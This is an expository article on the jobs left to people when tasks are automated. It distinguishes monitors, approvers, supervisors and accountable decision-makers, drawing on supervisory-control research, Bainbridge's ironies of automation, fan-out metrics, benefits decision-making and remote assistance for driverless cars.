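# Roles of humans in automated systems: monitoring versus accountable decision-making

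## Two jobs left to people when a task is automated

Automation is the transfer of all or part of a task from a person to a machine or computer program. Examples include autopilots, chemical plant control systems and, more recently, software that assesses applications for loans or benefits. People usually stay on after the transfer but do different work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, presents an influential framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

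*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sorts the effects of AI on jobs into seven pathways, including one in which AI or robots take people out of dangerous or degrading work altogether. But where employers automate to save money and AI comes to perform most of a job, the same paper finds that the human role shifts toward exceptions, validation or supervision. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) describes a similar change in programming, where routine, well-specified coding is the easiest part to automate and people keep the tasks that carry accountability, which they do with AI's help. Their new work includes directing the AI and verifying what it produces.

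Verifying a machine's output and being accountable for the result are different jobs. Any automated task therefore raises two questions: who notices and corrects failures, and who makes the decision and answers for it. A good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to both, especially when the same person is named in each.

In an automated plant, the controls keep temperatures and flows where they should be. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the operator's job as checking that the controls are working correctly and, if they aren't, taking over or calling someone more experienced. The operator probably did not choose the production target or the temperature at which the alarm sounds. If the plant runs for a month on settings that a manager picked to save fuel, and the product comes out spoiled, the operator may still have watched the panel faultlessly. Customers who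 want to know why the company ran the plant that way will need an explanation from the manager.

An official who signs a benefits decision must consider all the evidence, apply the law to the facts, and use any discretion reasonably and without bias, according to *ADM A1*, a chapter of the guide that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) writes for its benefits staff. A claimant who queries the decision should get an explanation, specific to their case, of why the official made it. For most of the benefits the chapter covers, a claimant who received no reasons can ask for them in writing, and the official must supply them within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. Once the department has reconsidered the decision, the claimant can appeal to a tribunal. The official acts in the name of the Secretary of State, the minister who could not make these decisions in person but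 is accountable to Parliament for them.

Someone here is clearly answerable for each decision, but a faulty machine could still go unnoticed. The department may divide the work, so that one member of staff gathers the information and another decides. If a program does the gathering and misreads one kind of payslip, each file will still look complete. The official can weigh what is in the file, sign, and give sensible reasons for every decision, but may never see enough similar cases together to suspect the program. Someone would have to compare many files, or check some of them against the original payslips, to catch the fault, and a duty to decide each case properly does not by itself give anyone that task.

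British benefits law allows an even wider separation. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, a computer may make a decision that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. The section does not require the officer to read any particular decision, and responsibility for running the computer is different from responsibility for a decision about one claimant. According to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the section presumes that humans are responsible for the computers, and the arrangement may amount to an unlawful delegation of authority if a human decision-maker exercises no oversight of the automated system.

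### Names for the roles

Five terms cover most of the positions that people hold around an automated system.

- An operator is the person whom an organisation assigns to work with an automated system while it runs, whatever the exact role.
- A monitor is a person who watches a system that acts without them and who can stop or correct it.
- An approver is a person without whose consent the system's output does not take effect.
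- A supervisor is a person who plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes in and learns from a process that a computer controls.
- An accountable decision-maker is a person with authority over a decision who must explain it to others and can face consequences for it.

"Operator" is the general term for both a monitor at a panel and an approver at a desk. A supervisor does a monitor's work but also gives the computer its instructions beforehand and learns from how it performed.

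"Accountable decision-maker" describes a person's relation to other people, and no machine need be involved. The term requires a forum, which is a person or body with the right to demand an account, such as a court, a regulator, a board, or the person affected by the decision. An approver is not always an accountable decision-maker. For example, a clerk is an approver if a payment cannot be released until the clerk clicks a button. But if the clerk has no real authority to refuse, or no forum can ask the clerk for reasons, then someone else is the accountable decision-maker, or possibly no one is.

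In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person to a gate if a process needs their contribution, and to a switch if the process runs without it but they can redirect it. Approvers are gates and monitors are switches. The comparison concerns only a person's place in the chain of causes, so someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is still a gate, but Baum and Laux do not count that person as an overseer.

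Usage varies across studies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) on five levels, according to the role left to the user. At the fourth level the user is an "approver", whom the agent involves only when it has failed, has reached a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. At the fifth level the user is an "observer", a monitor who can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

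*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates two tasks that the word "monitor" can cover. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour against benchmarks such as performance thresholds or legal standards, and intervening means responding to a risk found that way, for example by correcting an output, halting the process or escalating a case. The framework also divides the work among several people. An operator may check single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that frontline staff and developers are communicating. A group can therefore be responsible for catching failures even if some of its members never see an individual decision before it takes effect.

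One person can also hold several roles. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car cannot set or change its destination without the driver, so the driver is a gate for that choice. During the driving itself, the same driver only watches, ready to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find a more demanding combination among users of AI agents, who pursue their own goal with the system while authorising its actions, checking its choices and trying to foresee the consequences. Separate definitions are most useful in cases like these, because a user may perform one role well and another badly, and a single verdict on "the human" would hide the difference.

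### Engineering psychology, law and public administration

The question of who notices failures has its longest history in engineering psychology, or human factors, the study of how well people and equipment work together. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) divided the field's history since the Second World War into three waves. Researchers first studied the design of displays and controls, with attention to vision, hearing and the measurements of the human body. They then treated person and machine as a single control loop, because neither could be analysed separately. The third wave came with computers that could control a process themselves, leaving a person to direct and oversee it. The report came from a 1983 workshop of nine experts convened by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee's sponsors included NASA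 and research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and the report lists power plants, modern aircraft and military command centres as the systems concerned. The experts thought designers had mastered the first two waves but were "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer.

Work in this tradition is about what a person can see, remember and do in the time available. It deals less with who should have authority, perhaps because cockpits and control rooms already had a chain of command.

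Law and public administration start from authority. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, whereas today the authorities owe an account to citizens. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, not machines. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct, a forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view a private sense of responsibility is not enough, and neither is publishing information, because publication does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. Bovens notes that several languages, including French, German and Dutch, have no exact equivalent for "accountability" as distinct from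 "responsibility".

Public administration raises a further worry about discretion. Judges, police officers and social workers apply general policy to particular people. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, writes that they must treat everyone alike by following rules fixed in advance while also responding to each person's circumstances, and that doing more of one means doing less of the other. Algorithms appeal to governments that want consistency but alarm people who think that decisions about individuals call for individual judgement. Many governments have compromised by letting algorithms assist the people who decide, but requiring a person to keep some oversight or control so that the algorithm doesn't make the final judgement on its own. Green collected 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight, and legal duties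 to provide it have since spread.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several separate origins. In aviation, it refers to a person who prevents unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, to people whose responses are used to train a model. When a policy requires a human in the loop, the phrase alone therefore does not show whether that person should catch the system's errors or authorise its decisions.

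### An example: the benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office, with invented figures, illustrates the difference. Its system assesses 400 claims a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong, either granting a claim that the evidence and the law do not support or refusing one that they do. Nothing on the screen marks which claims those are. One officer works with the system and has six working hours a day.

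In version A, the system's decision takes effect unless the officer stops it. Even if the officer never opens a claimant's file, the claimant gets a decision, which may be right or wrong.

In version B, nothing takes effect until the officer approves it. If the officer does not get to a file, that claimant waits.

The claims, error rate, officer and hours are the same in both versions, but the officer is a monitor in version A and an approver in version B. In both, it is unclear who the accountable decision-maker is. It could be the officer, the manager who bought the system and judged one officer to be enough, or a minister who has never seen the office. To find out, a refused claimant would need to know who has the authority to change the decision, who must explain it, and whether that person faces any consequences if the explanation is bad.

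## The supervisor in supervisory-control research

The engineers who began to study supervisory control in the 1960s thought of the supervisor's job as including writing the system's instructions and revising them after poor results. The officer does neither of these tasks in either version of the benefits office.

The idea came from the practical problem of controlling a machine from far away. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how a person on Earth could use a mechanical arm on the moon. The operator would see the effect of each command about 2.6 seconds after sending it, and with an arm on Mars the wait would be at least 188 seconds. People facing such a delay tend to make a move, wait to see the result, and then make another. This is accurate, but the time they need grows roughly in proportion to the delay. A job of 50 moves would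 involve about two minutes of waiting on the moon and more than two and a half hours on Mars.

Since the operator has to wait once for each command, sending fewer, larger commands reduces the total delay. If the arm can carry out five moves on one command, the total wait for an arm on Mars falls to about half an hour. Ferrell and Sheridan therefore proposed a computer at the remote site that would process what the arm senses and make simple, routine decisions. The operator would occasionally set a series of subgoals, adjust the machine's settings and make up for its limited judgement. Another computer, next to the operator, would translate the commands and could simulate the arm, so that the operator could predict what the arm would do without waiting for a signal.

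Early laboratory work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggested that delegating part of a task changes how people do the rest. S. G. McCandlish asked operators to move a simulated block from one hole to another with as few commands as possible. After many hours of practice, they could hand parts of the task to automatic routines. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first, because the operators did worse on the part they still had to do themselves. Ferrell and Sheridan interpreted this to mean that people were using the routines to make the task easier, not to improve their score. When the routines contained bugs, the operators kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

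### A manager with a staff

The word "supervisory" is based on an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a manager who gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarize what happened for the manager. The more capable the staff are, the less the manager needs to be involved. A computer can take the staff's place both in carrying out directives and in summarizing results.

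The 1984 workshop report gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Only the strict one requires the computer to close a control loop, which means using the result of one action to guide the next, as a thermostat does when it measures a room and turns the heating on or off. Under the strict definition, people set the computer's starting conditions, occasionally adjust it and receive information from it, while the computer acts on new information with only their blanket authorisation. Under the broad definition, the computer may do no more than combine raw data into a display, or turn a short command into detailed movements, without responding to what happens next.

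A supervisor sees and acts through the computer in both cases, and may not know which kind is running. That could matter a good deal when conditions change, because a supervisor who wrongly assumes the computer will react has no reason to step in.

Two layers of computer usually sit between the supervisor and the task. The upper computer takes the supervisor's commands, summarises the state of the process and may offer advice. Each lower computer controls a specific piece of work. One upper computer can serve many lower ones, so one person can direct a whole plant. As a simple case of supervisory control, Sheridan and Hennessy describe a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

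The layers also separate the supervisor from the individual valves and motors. This is helpful in normal operation, when the supervisor is better off not having to follow each one, but during a fault it can make it very difficult to tell what state the system is in.

### Five steps on one job

In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the five activities that define a supervisor are steps in a cycle. Suppose a supervisor on a ship has to use a robot arm to remove the cover from a valve on the seabed. Twelve corroded nuts hold the cover in place.

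1. The supervisor plans the job by choosing the order of the nuts, the force that the arm may use and the point at which it should give up on a nut.
2. The supervisor instructs the computer. The arm is to grip a nut, give it half a turn and pull gently. If the nut resists, the arm turns it again, and if it comes free, the arm drops it in a box.
3. While the arm works, the supervisor monitors the picture and the force reading, and tightens the grip slightly without stopping the program.
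4. The arm slips on the seventh nut, which has lost its corners. The supervisor intervenes, removes that nut by direct control, and restarts the program at the eighth.
5. After the dive, the supervisor learns from the record that the worst nuts were all on one side, and decides to bring a cutting tool next time.

Information flows back through these steps at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments form a short loop, which takes seconds here. An intermediate loop runs from intervening back to instructing, as when the supervisor restarts the program after several minutes of manual work. The long loop runs from learning back to planning and may take days.

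Monitoring is only one of the five steps. A person whose job is to watch the arm and press "stop" does that step and part of the next. That person did not choose the force limit and may be unable to change it, so if the limit is wrong, the arm will slip again on the next dive. A person does not have to do every step, however. In the nuclear plants of 1984, electronics triggered the main safety systems in an extreme emergency, while people took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures.

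The supervisor sets goals, but usually within a larger goal that someone else has set. Sheridan and Hennessy's definition of planning includes choosing subgoals "relative to the given task goals". They also use Rasmussen and Lind's observation that the reasons for a decision lie one level above it and the means of carrying it out lie one level below. The supervisor on the ship can explain why the nuts came off in a certain order, but whoever ordered the work must explain why anyone opened the valve at all. A supervisor can therefore be accountable for decisions about the method without being accountable for the purpose.

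### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces its ten levels in full. The list below shortens them.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
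|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implements what the person hands over | All the work before that point |
| 2 | Helps to determine the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Also suggests an option | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and implements it on approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives ample notice | Stopping it in time |
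| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Asking for a report |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | Reading whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report it | Possibly nothing |

The person approves actions at level 5 and monitors them at level 6. From level 7 upwards, a person can at best correct the result afterwards. The scale ranks authority over an action but does not show who set the goal, wrote the instructions or revises them later. A pump could run at level 7 whether a supervisor plans its work carefully or nobody has looked at the settings for years.

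A single number also can't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the earlier example, the benefits official's program gathers the evidence and misreads one kind of payslip. On a single scale, this looks like a human decision because the official weighs the file and signs. When the four functions are rated separately, selecting the decision is manual, but acquiring the information, where the error occurs, is highly automatic.

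*Designing automation for human use* (2010), an article on the same model, makes the effects on people the primary test of how far to automate each function. It lists four: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what state a process is in, what that means and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the risks attached to its decisions are secondary criteria. Designers still have to judge how much loss of skill to accept in return for a lower workload.

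### Critics of levels, and the machine as teammate

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study human-machine teamwork, object that scales of this kind divide work between a person and a machine without describing how the two depend on each other. When a nut sticks on the seabed, the supervisor has to judge whether freeing it is worth the risk of snapping the bolt, and can't do so without the force reading from the arm. The arm can't continue sensibly without that judgement. Moving the arm from level 5 to level 6 changes who must act first, but both needs remain, and a designer can't tell from the level number that the force reading has to be on the screen.

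According to Tsamados and colleagues, Endsley and Kaber, as well as Feigh and Pritchett, have also raised concerns about the scale's usefulness and lack of empirical validation. Kaber added that it ignores moral responsibility and changes in the level of automation during an operation. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed about the lack of evidence. They argued that models of how an individual processes information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they wanted researchers to move from artificial situations to the problems faced by designers of real operating environments.

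Tsamados and colleagues prefer a rival model, human-machine teaming, in which control comes from people and machines working together rather than from human supervision alone. Using examples from defence and security, they argue that a fixed division of tasks breaks down when the surroundings change, because nobody can specify in advance every condition under which a person should step in. They think the problem is sharper with foundation models, AI models trained on vast datasets and adaptable to many tasks, because people instruct these systems in ordinary language throughout their use instead of mainly beforehand. They accept that teaming also faces serious obstacles.

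Defenders of the older approach reply that critics ask too much of the scale, which Sheridan later described as a rudimentary idea, meant as a way to think about machine behaviour and human roles and never as a guideline. They also argue that levels need not stay fixed. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the history of adaptive automation, in which tasks pass between person and machine as demands change. One such system let Apache helicopter pilots negotiate with the automation over which flight tasks each would perform. In experiments, adaptive automation has partly reduced some of the drawbacks of automation, such as uneven workload, but researchers have not settled whether the system or the user should control the switching.

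The usual expectation is that more automation improves routine performance and worsens the human response when the automation fails. Wickens, one of the co-authors, reported with other researchers in 2010 that the second effect does not necessarily follow, and he suggests that good displays and training can prevent it. (A later section covers how well people keep their attention and skills.) If he is right, a designer can't judge the quality of human control from the level of automation alone. That fits Johnson and Bradshaw's complaint fairly well, since displays and training are ways of supporting the exchange between person and machine.

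The supervisory-control and teaming models seem to overlap, since Sheridan and Hennessy's manager already relies on staff who interpret orders and report back. The teaming model better describes how person and machine interact during the work, particularly when either may need to take the lead. It is less helpful for deciding who is accountable for the result, because a forum still needs a person or an organisation to hold to account.

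### How many machines can one person supervise?

An operator can supervise only so many robots, just as a manager can supervise only so many staff. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, link this limit to the older problem of controlling robots at a distance. When an operator turns from robot A to robot B, robot A has to wait for its next command, much as it would if it were further away. The longer it waits, the less effective it becomes. A robot under direct remote control fails almost at once, while one that can follow a route alone keeps going for some time.

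Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turn this into a formula. "Neglect time" is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. "Interaction time" is how long the person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction "effort", because much of it is thought that no one can time directly.) Each robot takes up a share of the person's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. The number of robots that one person can handle, the fan-out, is the inverse of that share:

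fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a machine can run alone for 9 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up a tenth of a person's time. The fan-out, or the number of such machines one person can handle, is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The added 1 counts the machine the person is dealing with. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is close to 1.

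Olsen and Wood refine the count in *Fan-out* by dividing a robot's active time by its interaction time. If the machines in the example keep working during their minute of attention, the count is still 10. If they stop while they wait for instructions, the count is 9, because one of the ten is always idle.

Either figure depends on a perfect timetable, in which each machine needs help just as the person finishes with the one before. If all ten stop together, the last waits nine minutes. Machines also have to wait if each runs for 9 minutes on average and needs 1 minute of help on average, with both times varying at random (exponentially, in the standard queueing model). The average wait for help is then about two minutes, and on average only seven and a half of the ten machines are running. Yet the supervisor is idle for about a sixth of the shift. With five machines, the average wait falls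 to about half a minute, but the supervisor is idle more than half the time. An employer who looks only at the idle time will be tempted to add machines, which will then wait longer when several need help at once.

The inputs are also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These estimates were consistently too high, because real users redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, and gave it shorter tasks when they did not trust it to sort out small problems. Interaction time should rise with the number of robots, since the person has to review them all, pick one, recall what it was doing and work out a solution before giving a command. If the true neglect time in the example were 6 minutes and the true interaction time 2 minutes, the fan-out would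 be 4.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) to ask about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis that gives over 400,000 rides a week. This works out to one agent for about 43 vehicles.

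By the same figures, seventy agents on duty at any time have less than two minutes of working time for each ride. That is too little for them to be secretly driving the cars, as some online theories claim, or even watching each car throughout its journey.

The ratio of 43 to 1 is not a measured fan-out, though, because some of the 3,000 vehicles will be parked or charging, and the 70 agents include a specialist team for crashes and other incidents. More importantly, the formula requires how often a car requests help and how long each request takes. *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a Swedish trade-press article from etn.se on the companies' replies, reports that a typical interaction lasts only a few seconds, but all seven companies declined to give the frequency. If each request took ten seconds, an agent with 43 cars would be fully occupied once every car was requesting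 help about every seven minutes. Even an average frequency would not be enough, because a power cut that knocked out traffic lights across a city could prompt hundreds of requests within minutes.

Companies differ in what they let the assistants decide. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that the software in a Waymo car starts the exchange by requesting information, and can use or reject the assistant's advice. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle, and in most cases the software resolves the problem before an assistant replies. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the US-based specialist team could move a stopped vehicle. Waymo told Markey that its staff have never done so in on-road operations in the United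 States.

A Waymo agent is thus an operator but hardly a supervisor. The passenger chooses the destination and the company's engineers write and revise the instructions, so the agent has only a small part in the middle of the five-step cycle. The agent is not an approver either, because the car can proceed without the agent's consent. None of the ten levels describes this arrangement, in which a person proposes an action and the computer may decline it. Levels 3 and 4 describe the reverse. The case is good evidence for Johnson and Bradshaw's view that designers need to describe the dependence itself.

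Tesla gives its remote staff more power, allowing them to take direct control of a car as a last resort at up to ten miles per hour, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. During those moments the fan-out is 1, and every other car that needs the same person has to wait. Tesla refused to reveal how often this happens, saying the answer would expose trade secrets.

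Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published the findings in March and described a patchwork of safety practices across the industry. It argued that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards when nobody is behind the wheel than when there is a human backup. Competition is one explanation for the companies' secrecy about how often assistants step in. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, offered a less flattering one, that companies have an incentive to hide the figure because it would show how far the cars are from being truly autonomous. She may be right, but a low figure would be good publicity, and the companies have withheld that too, if they have it. Until they publish how often requests occur and how long they last, including at the busiest times, a regulator cannot check whether one agent for 43 cars is enough.

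## The monitor, and Bainbridge's argument that the job is impossible

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that monitoring even one machine can be an impossible job. Her paper deals mainly with industrial process plants and takes some examples from the flight deck. She calls a result an irony when it is the opposite of what one might expect. Her central irony is that automation leaves the operator with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone running the process from moment to moment.

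Her argument rests on six premises, which she did not number herself:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest includes noticing when the automatic system fails, and then taking over or calling someone who can.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, and a current picture of what it is doing.
4. People gain all three by controlling the process. In someone who only watches, they fade or never form.
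5. Nobody can keep watching effectively for an event that hardly ever happens.
6. The owners installed the computer because it decides better than a person, so a person cannot check its decisions one by one as it makes them.

This list supports two conclusions that readers often merge. The first five premises support a psychological conclusion, that a person who only monitors will probably miss a fault or handle it badly after noticing it. The sixth supports a logical conclusion, that a person's disagreement with a machine that makes better decisions is no good reason to think the machine is wrong. Training, rest breaks and better displays could ease the psychological problem but not the logical one, which would remain even for an operator who never tired or forgot anything. The logical conclusion also holds only if the person has no independent standard to judge by, a condition Bainbridge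 does not spell out.

### What taking over requires

Bainbridge was writing about designers who saw operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so tried to eliminate them. She replies that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators the tasks they cannot think how to automate, so an operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for doing them.

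Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend this complaint to the whole field of human factors. They trace the designers' attitude to Paul Fitts, who in 1951 compared people with machines function by function and stressed how fallible people were. In their view, the field has treated variation in how people work as a liability ever since, although systems keep running only because people adapt to conditions that no design or procedure covered. One of their examples is a study of anaesthetic teams who had new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, the teams had to follow an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, assigning labels and arranging windows to get what they came to call the "normal" screen, on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

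This supports Bainbridge's argument more than it undermines it. If people are there to handle what the designer did not foresee, it makes little sense to give them a job that weakens their ability to do so.

Manual skill is the plainest case. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. This skill deteriorates without use, so a once-experienced operator who has been watching the automatic controls may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process also depends on use, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

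Even a highly skilled operator, though, has to build the current picture afresh each time. It consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that will be useful later. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something is also likely to be wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual, and will probably have neither.

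Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, compares these claims with accident reports, including some from investigations Strauch worked on for the US National Transportation Safety Board. In one case, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea conditions into its automated navigation system, raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, and then handed over to the second mate. Within minutes the ship was turning much more sharply. The mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators are advised to do, but each correction made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

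The mate took over and set the process into oscillation, as Bainbridge had warned could happen. But the accident is better evidence that operators lack a current picture of the process than that their skills fade, because the mate had only just come on watch and did not know the settings. It is also a difficult case for Hollnagel and Dekker, because people who adapt without knowing what the machine is doing can make matters worse. Strauch chose accidents that illustrate the argument, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

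### Watching for what hardly ever happens

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies published in 1950 and writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not check equipment effectively if it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

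Bainbridge describes the monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible", and as one of the worst types of job, because it gives people no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility demands. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She uses the example to show how much skill matters to people, who lose status as well as interest when their work is reduced to monitoring. The operators may also have been sensibly keeping their skills in practice.

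Flying became much safer after Bainbridge argued that monitors can't do their job, which seems to count against her. When her paper came out, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. By 2017, when Strauch wrote, airlines had replaced almost their whole fleets with highly automated aircraft, and the country's latest fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013.

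Strauch credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training, along with systems that warn pilots about high ground, bad weather and other aircraft. Many of these changes either make failures rarer or use another machine to detect problems. The safety record is therefore compatible with what Bainbridge wrote about the monitor. It does rule out the stronger claim, sometimes drawn from her paper, that adding automation and leaving a person to watch it makes a system more dangerous overall.

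### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge writes that the human monitor has "an impossible task". She thought the difficulty of sustaining attention was a less serious problem than having to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than the operator. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge more generally whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if the owners bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle what is acceptable.

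In the hypothetical benefits office, the system gets 8 of its 400 daily claims wrong. Suppose the officer had time to decide every claim afresh, got 10 percent wrong, and made mistakes unrelated to the system's. On an average day they would disagree about 46 claims. The system would be right on about 39 of those and the officer on about 7. An officer who overrode the system at every disagreement would raise the number of wrong decisions from 8 to 40.

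The disagreements are still useful, because they narrow the search for about 7 of the day's 8 errors from 400 files to 46. Those 46 files will contain fewer of the errors if the officer and the system tend to get the same difficult claims wrong. But the officer needs another test to identify the errors, and thinking about each file again in the same way is unlikely to provide one.

Sometimes a test is easy to find. If the system grants a claim but addresses the letter to the claimant's old flat, the officer can find the mistake by comparing the address with the claimant's latest form. The officer can do this even though the system is better at assessing claims, just as people can check a finished sudoku that they couldn't have solved.

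An unlawful ground for refusal is similar. If the system refuses a claim because of the claimant's religion, and the law forbids that, the refusal is wrong however accurate the system is in general. But the officer has to be able to see the ground. If the system gives no reason, or relies on postcodes that correlate with religion, the officer is unlikely to find the fault by reading one file.

Now suppose that the system predicts which claimants will find work within six months, and does so better than any officer because it draws on many thousands of past cases. An officer reads a file and feels sure that the prediction is wrong. Bainbridge is right about this case, because nothing in the file can settle the matter and the officer can only compare the prediction with their own, less accurate judgement of the same question. An officer who knows that the claimant received a job offer this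 morning is much better placed to correct the system, which did not have that information. After six months, the office can also check the predictions against who actually found work, but that is too late to help the officer who was supposed to catch the error at the time.

Checking a better decider is therefore impossible only when the checker has just a weaker version of the same judgement to rely on. If there is an independent standard as exact as a match between two addresses, a program can do the checking instead, and can apply the standard to all 400 claims without the lapses of attention a bored person would have. Bainbridge makes this point about displays, arguing that if a computer can work out what the readings should be, it should also monitor them. A person is most needed for checks that have an independent standard which is hard to write down as a rule, such as whether a refusal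 deals with the explanation the claimant actually gave.

### What the remedies solve

More than half of Bainbridge's paper is about remedies. She recommends alarms where a person has to notice an unlikely event quickly, and if necessary "alarms on alarms". Alarms help the operator notice a problem, but the operator still has to work out what is wrong, and Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse people. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms alerted the control centre almost at once. According to Strauch, the staff took them for a sign of a gap in the flow of oil and twice ran the pumps to close it, which sent more oil out through the hole. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake. More than 17 hours passed before an employee at the site told them what had happened.

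Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In another of Strauch's cases, a Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines on the way to San Francisco. The autopilot held course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust, until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea.

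Automatic shutdown removes the need for anyone to take over, and Bainbridge recommends it where stopping is simple and cheap. It does not work for an aircraft in flight. If operators can safely leave a process alone for several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If the process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

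Practice preserves skill and knowledge. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if managers find that idea laughable. Some managers do seem to oppose manual practice. Strauch reports that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. The crew had not noticed that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling their speed. Simulators have limits because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The pipeline staff had trained on one, but the exercises had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, and she found it ironic to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

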